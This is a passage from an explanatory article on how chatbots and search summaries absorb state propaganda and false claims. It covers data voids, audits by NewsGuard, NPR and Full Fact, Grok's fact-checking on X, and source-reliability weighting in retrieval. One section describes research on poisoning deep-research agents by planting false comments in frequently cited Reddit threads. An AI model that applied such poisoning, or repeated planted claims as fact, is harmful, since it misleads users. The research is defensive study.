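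Newspapers rarely report that an event, such as the fall of a village, did not happen. Anyone who invents an event therefore also creates a data void, which lasts at least until the story spreads far enough for a fact-checker to notice.

A void is a shortage of reliable pages, and planting is one reason an unreliable page gets published. The two can occur together, and in a case like Volnoye the false answer may need both. A search would have returned nothing to repeat without the Russian reports, and the model could have compared them with a reliable report if one had existed. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, made a similar point about the two audits of 2025, arguing that propaganda does best on obscure subjects until it attracts attention and rebuttal.

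Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found evidence in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are abundant and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Both planted falsehoods and a lack of journalism can create these conditions. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data, so a fact-check can help even if later searches miss it.

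GDI also tested blocking the sites that planted false claims, by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that blocking is useless, but the result fits NewsGuard's warning that a chatbot that blocked the Pravda network could still pick up the same claims from the original sources, because the network copies its stories.

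Demos, a British think tank, studied how language models handle claims planted by a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Wagner mercenary group, created the foundation, which is under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 52% refuted them, and the remaining 31% used its narratives without naming the source. An audit that counted only outright agreement could easily miss this last group, and those answers omit the detail that would have made most readers suspicious.

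### What chatbots cite about the war

Other researchers have counted the sources that chatbots cite, which is quicker than judging every statement. Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages for *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism. Russian state-attributed sources, such as the broadcaster RT and sites linked to Russian intelligence, appeared in 18% of the 300 answers. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that hinted at a pro-Russian view and 24% for questions that demanded support for one.

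Only two links went to the Pravda network. This gives some support to the void account, because the questions concerned large subjects that many other sources cover, such as peace talks, NATO and refugees. But gaps in coverage cannot be the full explanation, because RT and similar outlets still appeared.

The rise from 11% to 24% is less damning than it looks, because a chatbot that cites Russian state media may be doing what the user asked. One of the most loaded prompts asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe, and Russian state media are an obvious place to find that allegation. A count of links doesn't measure whether the answer tells the user what kind of outlet it is citing, which is what matters in such cases.

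In another respect 18% is too low, because Maristany de las Casas did not count influencers as state sources. Some of the X posts that Grok cited were by pro-Russian influencers who often amplify RT. ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted by an obscure Azerbaijani site when answering the same question in Italian, Spanish and German. A filter that checks only the web address would have let that article through. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that an investigation by Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still gave users access to Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

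Results are more reassuring for claims that fact-checkers have already addressed. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 such claims about health, climate change, US politics, the war and local matters. Depending on the assistant, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the sources with a credibility rating were rated low. GPT-4o, Perplexity and Qwen Chat had higher rates on the war than overall, and GPT-4o's 4.6% was the highest on any topic. About three-quarters of the disinformation sources on the war were Russian propaganda outlets, including the Pravda network.

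These low rates are expected without voids. Every claim came from a fact-check, so a search had a good chance of finding one, and the two GPT models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. The rates also seem to understate a user's actual exposure. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so although only 2% of its rated sources had low credibility, 15% of its conversations contained at least one disinformation site.

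Vykopal and colleagues also varied the user's attitude. GPT-4o cited slightly more low-credibility sources when the user believed the claim and wanted confirmation (2.7%) than when the user was checking it (1.8%), while Perplexity showed no such increase. Qwen Chat rarely cited low-credibility sources, but in the answers where it did, about 60% of the factual statements relied on them, which an average over all answers would hide.

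### When search replaced refusals

NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots for false claims in the news generally. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots spread false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, almost double the 18% of a year earlier.

McKenzie Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, blames web search. As Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reports her argument, chatbots used to decline some questions or say that their data ended too early. Now they search, and the results may contain material that somebody put there to deceive them. The rest of NewsGuard's figures allow a rough check:

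| Answers | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer either way | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Refusals disappeared, while false answers rose by 17 points and correct answers by 14. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. Most people would risk getting a wrong concert date, but they probably should not risk a false accusation against the residents of a hostel.

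NewsGuard's figures do not show that search was responsible, because the models also changed during the year, and presumably the claims did too. A proper test would put the same questions to the same chatbot with search on and off. Suzgun and colleagues did this for well-covered news and found that search helped a great deal. Sadeghi's explanation is more plausible for voids, where a chatbot must either refuse to answer or use whatever the search turns up.

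The scores also varied between products, from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Perplexity scored 47%, even though Vykopal and colleagues found that it cited the most credible sources of the assistants they tested. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because only NewsGuard included prompts designed to produce falsehoods.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% in January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten false claims. That may be an improvement on 35%, but each round uses only ten claims, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones could move the average by several points.

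NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells ratings of news sources and data about false claims, and offers them to AI companies as a safeguard against the failures its audits measure. Its analysts know the claims well, and this interest doesn't make the audits wrong, but it makes it more important that outsiders can check them. Alyukov and colleagues complain that the March 2025 report came without the full set of prompts or the coding scheme. Greene and Shapiro also have an interest, because they ask businesses to support tools like theirs. Their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), criticises earlier audits for small sets of questions and opaque methods, and describes its own procedure as reproducible.

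### Chatbots, summaries and ordinary search in July 2026

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on the same questions. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread on social media and websites since December 2025. Each narrative became two questions, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and NPR judged the answers.

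The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, examined it accurately and reached the right conclusion. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise.

The AI summaries on search pages did worse, though they debunked a majority of the narratives overall. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of them, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

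NPR then compared complete failures, in which nothing challenged the falsehood. Chatbots failed this way less often than ordinary search results, and the summaries did so more often. The comparison favored the search engines, because a results page passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the false story, and a user might never have clicked that link. The chatbots' lead is therefore probably real, at least for these narratives. NewsGuard had written a fact-check for each narrative, so if a search could find those fact-checks, none of the questions completely lacked accurate sources.

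Caveats did not always make up for a false claim. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*. *Le Point* had published no such story, and the claim came from a video imitating the magazine. A caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph. Wack told NPR that a caveat is better than none, but doubted that one so far down excuses what comes before it.

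Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. The second point is fair and applies to nearly every audit of this kind, because the results describe questions about false stories rather than typical searches. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism and said that it fixes faulty answers continuously. Microsoft said that its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The queries that NPR reported to Microsoft as failures no longer produce a summary, so the company has in effect gone back to refusing, though perhaps only for those queries. OpenAI pointed to its rule that ChatGPT should rely on evidence from reliable sources, and Anthropic and Meta described their safeguards in general terms. Grok's developer did not reply.

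State-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a narrative than in those where it succeeded. This is weak evidence that sources matter even for a chatbot that often resists such sites. The correlation may instead reflect a lack of good sources on the harder questions.

Searching in several languages can fill some gaps in information. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, recalled conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said chatbots still found and summarised the debunkings. But language can also bias answers. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls so much of what people publish in Chinese.

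### User-generated pages and research agents

Well-covered subjects may be less safe than the void account suggests. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, rely on a small set of pages that the public can edit or add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. The same pages kept turning up for different questions on a subject, even well-covered ones such as investments and restaurants. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research.

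Running more searches therefore gives less protection than one might expect. If a dozen searches lead to the same thread, a false comment added to it may influence reports on many different questions. The planter does not need a network of 150 websites or a subject that little has been written about, because the page already appears in the search results. The researchers did not alter any live pages, so they cannot say how often real planters succeed. But some people seem to be trying. After early publicity about the work, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that somebody was targeting it and changed their rules.

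Excluding all user-generated content blocked the manipulation but made the reports worse, probably because forums contain first-hand accounts that other pages lack. Simple automatic filters did not reliably detect the planted text, perhaps because a false recommendation in a forum looks much like an honest one.

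## Chatbots that check posts on the platform where they appear

X users can ask a chatbot to judge a post by replying "@grok is this true?" Perplexity, the AI search company, runs a similar bot on X. The user usually sees the post before asking about it, whereas a research agent may read a doctored Reddit thread that its user never sees. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests in English to the two bots between February and September 2025. Either chatbot may judge a post partly by other posts, such as the replies below it or the results of a search on X, and sometimes by a *Community Note*, a correction that X users write and rate and that X shows under the post.

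### When a check is circular

Suppose someone sees the accusation about the Marlow Street fire in her feed and tags Grok in a reply to check it. A search of X for the words of the accusation returns mostly posts that repeat it. If Grok answers that several posts confirm the story, it is treating repetitions of the accusation as evidence that it is true.

The factors from the calculation about copied posts allow a more exact definition. Let C be the claim in the post and e another text in Grok's input. Given that the post exists, the factor for e, or its strength as evidence, is

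strength of e = P(e appears | C is true) / P(e appears | C is false)

A plain copy has a strength of 1, and a text that counts against the claim has a strength below 1. A check is circular if the chatbot becomes more confident in a claim because of texts whose authors simply took it from the post being checked.

This definition does not depend on where a text appears. A newspaper article that rests only on the accusation provides no further evidence for it. A neighbour's own video of smoke coming from the loading bay is evidence against the accusation, even if she posted it on X as a reply. A Community Note also exists only because of the post, but a contributor who has read the investigators' findings is much more likely to write that a battery charger caused the fire if the accusation is false than if it is true. The note's strength is therefore well below 1, and relying on it is not circular.

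Using a post as evidence about itself is harmless when the question is about the post. If a user asks what a joke means, or whether a minister wrote something, the post or the minister's account is the best place to look. Retrieved copies are also harmless if the model gives them no weight, although Schuster and colleagues' experiments with repeated tables suggest that many models do. Treating repetition as evidence can also make a chatbot too sceptical. Twenty people who reply "fake" without checking have added no evidence, but a chatbot that counts their replies may reject a true post.

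Readers can rarely tell what kind of evidence Grok used. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, had a language model classify 30,390 of Grok's answers from early 2026. Of these, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no grounds. When an answer mentions only "reports", a reader cannot tell whether these came from news agencies or were copies of the post being checked.

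### A fake airport video

In June 2025, after Iran fired missiles at Israel in retaliation for Israeli strikes, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport that he said was Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv. The post got more than 6.8 million views. The user insisted that the video was real and challenged people to check it with Grok. He tagged the bot himself, and it replied that the video was likely fabricated. Users then tagged Grok 353 times about the video and received 312 replies. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* compares those replies.

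Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The figure rises to 34% if it includes replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes denied and confirmed the destruction within the same minute. The news is unlikely to have changed that quickly, so the contradictions probably came from randomness in how the model generates text, the wording of the requests, or differences in what each search returned.

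The wrong replies had more than one source. Some attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion on 4 May. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also misreported the video's text as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. The model fabricated those words and did not need a post to supply them. DFRLab's study is therefore weak evidence that other users' posts caused the errors.

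Grok's response to the Community Note is better evidence that it depends on its context. Grok had not managed to establish from the images that the video was inauthentic. The earliest screenshot of the note, a few sentences written by X users, dates from 2:39 PM Eastern time, and Grok began citing it at 2:40 PM. Grok went on to use the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, and DFRLab found that Grok's accuracy improved. The video had not changed, and xAI is unlikely to have replaced the model in that minute, so the note probably caused the improvement.

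The same dependence would be dangerous if the note were wrong. DFRLab had no false note to test this with, but Grok quickly adopted the correct one with no sign that it had first checked the contributors' reasoning. Some of Grok's later replies still said that the footage appeared to be real, and outsiders cannot tell whether the note was missing from Grok's input or was there but did not affect the answer.

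X doesn't record when a note becomes visible, so the time is approximate. DFRLab also gives no error rate for the period after the note, which makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

### Accurate news about the wrong question

Another AI-generated video from the same week showed buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok told several users that the video appeared to be real, relying on current reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reporting was accurate, but it was about the strikes rather than the video.

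A post with a video usually makes two claims, that an event happened and that the footage shows it. News reports of missiles hitting Tel Aviv are strong evidence for the first claim but very weak evidence for the second, because people may share both real and fake footage after a real strike. The Houthi attack misled Grok about the airport in the same way. Zhang and colleagues measured this error using documents that answered a slightly different question. Weighting sources by their reliability would not prevent it, since all three outlets would have scored well.

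The check also wasn't circular. The journalists had not based their reports on the fake video, so Grok had independent evidence, but that evidence supported the wrong claim.

Grok also told one user that an account called Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military and told another that it was not. It was equally inconsistent about a second official-looking account. Both accounts had X's blue checkmark, which once meant that X had verified the owner's identity but now comes with a paid subscription. An account's name and badge are part of its claim to be official, so a chatbot that treats them as evidence for that claim is reasoning in a circle.

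Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. The user who posted the rumour had made the same post earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's answers, and all of them stated that Grok could not verify the claim. One possible reason is that no accurate report described a real event similar enough to be mistaken for confirmation.

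### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

DFRLab chose its examples because they had gone viral during a war. To measure more broadly, Renault and his colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of posts that the bots had answered. They have revised their paper several times. The February 2026 figures come from the paper's abstract, and the figures for the latest version, from September 2026, come from Wack and Warren.

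| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Grok and Perplexity | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the earlier version, Grok's score was significantly lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. In the later version, the gap was 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance with 188 posts. The gap narrowed because Grok's score rose a little in the larger sample and the fact-checkers agreed with each other less.

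Grok's score of 57.9% is close to the 59.3% rate at which one professional fact-checker matched another when labeling posts false, uncertain or true. Another professional added to the panel would presumably have scored about as well as Grok did. The score doesn't mean that Grok got two posts in five wrong, because many posts that people ask about mix a fact with an insinuation or leave out a date, and reasonable people will label them differently.

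The comparison doesn't show that Grok is as reliable as a professional fact-checker. An agreement rate counts a mismatch between "false" and "uncertain" the same as one between "false" and "true", so Grok could disagree with fact-checkers as often as they disagree with each other but make worse errors. Two fact-checkers who disagree about a post may also both recognize what makes it hard to judge, whereas Grok's replies about the airport were confident and contradictory.

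In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, or about one in seven, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through xAI's developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. The surrounding thread or the bot's instructions on X may have made its answers worse, but the models may also have differed in other ways.

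### How often a Community Note is available

The note under the airport video helped Grok a great deal, but few posts have one. Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". After excluding deleted posts and replies inside conversations, they had 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts, which they matched to X's public Community Notes records.

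Grok judged 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the remaining 2.1%. Of the 19,042 posts that it judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Grok evidently does not just agree with every post it is asked to check. The even split also makes the task harder than it would be if people asked only about falsehoods, because a chatbot cannot do well by routinely answering "false".

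Some of these verdicts by Grok are wrong. Wack and Warren put a sample of 600 requests to Perplexity's search model. Among the claims it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They point out that two models that make the same error will agree without being right. This could well happen if both retrieve copies of the same false claim.

Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of the queried posts, and X displayed a note on 3.3%, or 968 posts. Only 55 of those 968, about one in 530 of all the queried posts, had a displayed note before the first request to Grok. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that request, while Grok typically answered in 59 seconds. People who ask the next day are more likely to find a note, since 82.7% of the displayed notes had appeared within a day.

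Bobek and colleagues found much the same sequence in their sample from spring 2025. Users had called Grok before the note became visible on 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a note raters found helpful. The median time from a post to its first such note was 21 hours. Requests to verify something came about 6 hours after the post, later than any other kind of request but still well before the typical note.

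X also displays only notes that mark a post as "potentially misleading", although contributors can instead mark a post as "not misleading". X displayed none of the 2,981 notes that contributors wrote to confirm that queried posts were accurate, even though raters found these notes helpful somewhat more often than the critical ones (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). A chatbot that relies on displayed notes therefore cannot find evidence in them that a post is accurate.

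If Grok's verdicts are taken as correct, the lack of a displayed note is very weak evidence that a post is true. No note was displayed on 98.4% of the true posts and 93.0% of the false ones, so a missing note multiplies the odds that a post is true by only 98.4/93.0, or about 1.06. A displayed note is more informative. It multiplies those odds by 1.6/7.0, or about 0.23, which cuts them to less than a quarter of what they were.

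A note can also object to a post without disputing its facts. X displayed 171 notes on 152 posts that Grok had judged true. A language model classified 98 of the notes as rejecting the post's central claim. It classified another 64 as accepting or not disputing the claim but objecting to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail. Such a post may be both true and misleading. Where the note rejected the central claim, either Grok or the note could be wrong. Notes usually appear after the first request to Grok, so Grok had probably answered most of the requests in these cases without seeing the note.

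If people ask Grok about a post instead of writing or requesting a note, this could reduce the supply of notes that Grok relies on as evidence. Indicator, a news site that reports on online deception, describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared note activity in the three months after Grok's launch on X with the trend from the three months before. Note requests, contributors, written notes and ratings all fell below that trend. However, three months is a short basis for a trend, and Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of requests to Grok under a post and the post's chance of getting a helpful note.

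The decline has not lasted, at least in the number of notes written. Wack and Warren's yearly figures add up to about 1.05 million notes in 2024, 810,000 in 2025 and 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the recovery may come from AI contributors, which X began to admit in September 2025. Indicator reports that their share of helpful notes rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early January. If an AI contributor wrote its note from the same pages that Grok retrieves, citing the note adds little independent support to Grok's answer.

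### Before and after a fact-check appears

Professional fact-checks can fill the same gap as notes, and they can confirm true claims as well as reject false ones. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began questioning chatbots about claims just before publishing its articles on them, and again afterwards. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models.

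Full Fact published the results of the first five months in August. They list 39 major errors, 33 from before Full Fact's articles appeared and six from after, though one entry can cover several chatbots. Before the relevant article appeared, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Grok also accepted an AI-generated image of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire, after a real arson attack on such ambulances in London.

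Afterwards, every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer. Grok also corrected itself about the ambulances and referred to Full Fact's article, but it continued to accept a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II space mission, although Grok had by then used the fact-check to correct the same mistake. Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

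The drop from 33 errors to six suggests that publication helped, and the chatbots' references to Full Fact's articles make that more likely. But other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its 39 errors. Its reporters had already decided that the claims were worth checking, which makes them harder than the average question.

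OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT product. It added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files themselves, and that this mattered for interpreting the results. The second objection has some merit, because a model that cannot open a link has only the surrounding words, so the test may not show much about its ability to recognise a fake picture. But ChatGPT was still wrong to call a picture real without having seen it. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, it named an Israeli outlet, a date and a street in Tel Aviv, all wrong for that video.

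Google replied that the models were out of date and that most people do not use its AI through the developer channel. Two of the three Gemini models did belong to an older generation, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from the newest generation at the time and also made errors, two of which persisted after publication. Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website and said that its system "consistently debunked" them. Full Fact's articles were already online by then, so the retest cannot show how Gemini would have answered in the hours before they were published. X did not respond to Full Fact.

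During the 2026 war in Iran, a fact-checker's work reached Grok's answers on a larger scale. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. There were three on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked, 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, with nearly two-thirds of the mentions in the first two days of the war.

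Many of them concerned the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Videos from the school spread quickly, and some users claimed that the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. The widely shared footage was genuine. Factnameh traced key footage to the school within hours, and Grok repeatedly cited that finding. X's rule would have prevented a Community Note confirming the footage from appearing under the video, but a note could have corrected the posts that denied it. Factnameh's finding came from examining the footage and the location, so Grok was not checking posts against copies of themselves.

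ASL19 counted Grok's mentions of Factnameh but did not measure accuracy. Grok may have cited Factnameh and still got the answer wrong, and the count excludes replies that did not mention it. ASL19 also reports that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material during the war. The count does show that a small specialist organisation can supply evidence for a chatbot's replies in languages the organisation does not publish in.

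Some fact-checkers prevent chatbots from finding their articles, perhaps by accident. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and 22.6% did not know whether they did. A block that keeps articles out of training data may also keep them out of search results. On a narrow subject, that can leave a data void even though a good fact-check exists.

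### Effects on the people who ask

In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the researchers told participants which model had written the check, responses to Grok, but not to Perplexity, divided along party lines. The divided response is the more realistic result for Grok, because users on X have to tag the bot by name and so always know which one they are reading.

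Users' choice of fact-checking bot also seems to depend partly on their party. People who ask Grok to check posts are more likely to be Republicans, and people who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Both groups ask more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

Results from other experiments are mixed. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large studies in the United States and Britain, in which people generally believed false news less after an AI fact-check than after a human one. The difference was mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both. The studies used news from 2020 and 2022, before Grok existed. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna,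 Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. These results are compatible if people tend to believe AI fact-checks even when the checks are wrong.

Each answer reaches few people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes, and 76.8% of users had asked the bot only once. A Community Note, once it is added, appears under the post for everyone who sees it, but a reader who scrolled past the airport video would have had to open the replies to find Grok's answer, and might have found several that contradicted each other.

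## Weighting sources by reliability

A chatbot that checks a post may retrieve a fact-checker's finding along with dozens of copies of the post. A *reliability weight* is a number that raises or lowers a source's influence on the ranking or the answer. Developers can use these weights to exclude sources from the search, reorder the results, tell the model how far to trust each text, or take a weighted vote among the sources.

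Many models already rank institutions above social media users, but repetition reversed that ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*. Developers who set the weights themselves can at least inspect and test them.

### Excluding sources

The simplest rule compares a source's reliability *r*, a number from 0 to 1, with a threshold *t*:

keep a document only if r(source) ≥ t

An allowlist gives approved sources a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, while a blocklist gives a weight of 0 only to the sources it names. xAI's filters work this way, restricting a search to certain X accounts or leaving some out.

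An allowlist can leave many questions unanswered. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, shortly before Iceland's referendum on resuming membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles approved by the service's editors and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers.

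The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of the reviews and the archive answers in 48.5%. Most of the archive answers that did not address the question were statements that the archive had too little information, which is unsurprising because its articles dated from 2011 to 2013. When the archive did have an answer, reviewers more often considered it nearly ready to publish (87%, against 72% for the web). Reviewers flagged at least one cited source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers. The flagged answers read about as well as the others and addressed the question about as often, so a reader could not have spotted the weak sources from the writing.

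The prompt for the web answers included a list of trusted sites, which the model could ignore. When Einarsson and colleagues reran the questions, 21% of citations went to listed sites with the list in the prompt and 12% without it. Restricting citations to the listed sites would require software that enforces the list.

In the Marlow Street case, a filter that blocked all posts would remove the rumour and also any neighbour's video of the loading bay. In the first hour, the chatbot would have no sources left and would have to say it did not know. That answer is much better than a false accusation, but it's a poor one if a video was available.

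### Changing the order of results

A ranker can combine reliability with similarity:

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × reliability

λ sets how much reliability matters. Suppose a post has a similarity of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.2, while a newspaper report has 0.75 and 0.9 (all invented).

| λ | Post | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.830 | 0.765 |
| 0.18 | 0.774 | 0.777 |
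| 0.3 | 0.690 | 0.795 |

The post leads by 0.15 in similarity and the report by 0.70 in reliability. Their combined scores are equal when 0.15 × (1 − λ) = 0.70 × λ, which gives a λ of about 0.18. The report ranks first when λ is above that value.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply the two numbers instead:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × r(s)

Here *s* is the type of source that document *d* comes from, and r(s) is what they write as λ(s). They chose the values by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The post above scores 0.36 and the report 0.56. Even a post that matches the question perfectly scores only 0.40, so any established newspaper's report with a similarity above about 0.53 outranks every post.

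One system takes the 15 most similar documents, multiplies each one's similarity score by its reliability weight, and keeps the best five. In a test with ten questions and 120 health documents, the share of the top five that was relevant to the question rose from 48% to 72%. But relevance here meant matching the question's topic, and the weights contain no information about topic. The share probably rose because the reliable documents in this collection also happened to fit the questions well.

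The more important test used ten misleading documents that the researchers had written and labelled as user posts or AI-generated text. Across ten questions, these documents took 16 of the 50 top-five places under ordinary ranking and 14 under weighted ranking. The number of misleading documents in the top five fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The improvement was small, particularly given that the labels were accurate. When the researchers labelled false documents as a more reliable type, the weights suppressed them less well.

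Reranking only reorders what the search has found. If every result about the fire is a social media post, every score shrinks by the same factor and the rumour still ranks first. A ranker of this kind therefore also needs a score threshold below which the system declines to answer.

The size of the gaps between weights matters too. On four of the questions, the researchers tried weights that differed by at most 0.25, and the share of relevant results rose only from 50% to 55%. It reached 80% with differences of up to 0.65 or 0.89. The system also adjusted the weights after each question, using the correct labels as feedback. A type of source that never reached the top five received no adjustment, so a type that starts with a low weight may keep it even if it should be higher.

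### Telling the model how far to trust each text

Ranking leaves the model free to believe whichever document it likes once several have arrived. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, therefore put a label of high, medium or low credibility beside each document in the input. With low as 1 and high as 3, they calculated it like this:

credibility = min( max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S )

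R is the document's relevance, T is its age when the user asks the question, and S is the reliability of its source. The brackets around T / threshold round the result down, so a document loses one level each time its age passes another multiple of the threshold. A fresh, highly relevant rumour from an unreliable account has R = 3 and S = 1, so it scores 1. High relevance can make up for a bad source in the additive score, but taking the minimum prevents this. It also means that low relevance can lower the score of a document from a good source. The newspaper report on Marlow Street might have R = 2 and S = 3, and would get only "medium" because the reporter did not use the rumour's words.

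Most of the models Pan and colleagues tried made little use of the labels. The researchers therefore gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers and had it explain them by referring to the labels, then trained smaller models on about 15,000 of these examples. They tested the models on 480 four-option news quiz questions. The input mixed genuine news with fake reports that language models had written, some in the style of Twitter posts, and half to three-quarters of the documents were fake.

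ChatGPT scored 23.1% without labels, about what guessing would give, and 40.8% with them. Llama 2 7B improved only from 17.9% to 21.3%, and the largest Llama 2 got worse. The best trained model, based on Mistral 7B, reached 61.3%, compared with 31.5% for an untrained Mistral model given the same labels. All the fakes had low source reliability, so even the trained model failed to use much of the information in the labels.

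Newer models may not need this training, since the best ones that Shao and colleagues tested made good use of stated reliabilities. Finding a source for those reliability labels is the harder problem.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, measured how much depends on that. Their system breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A language model scores the credibility of each statement in advance. When a question arrives, the system ranks the statements:

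reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

The system performed best in tuning with α = 0.4, which weights credibility slightly more than relevance. It links the highest-scoring statements into chains that lead from the question to an answer, and gives the model either the statements or the full documents they came from.

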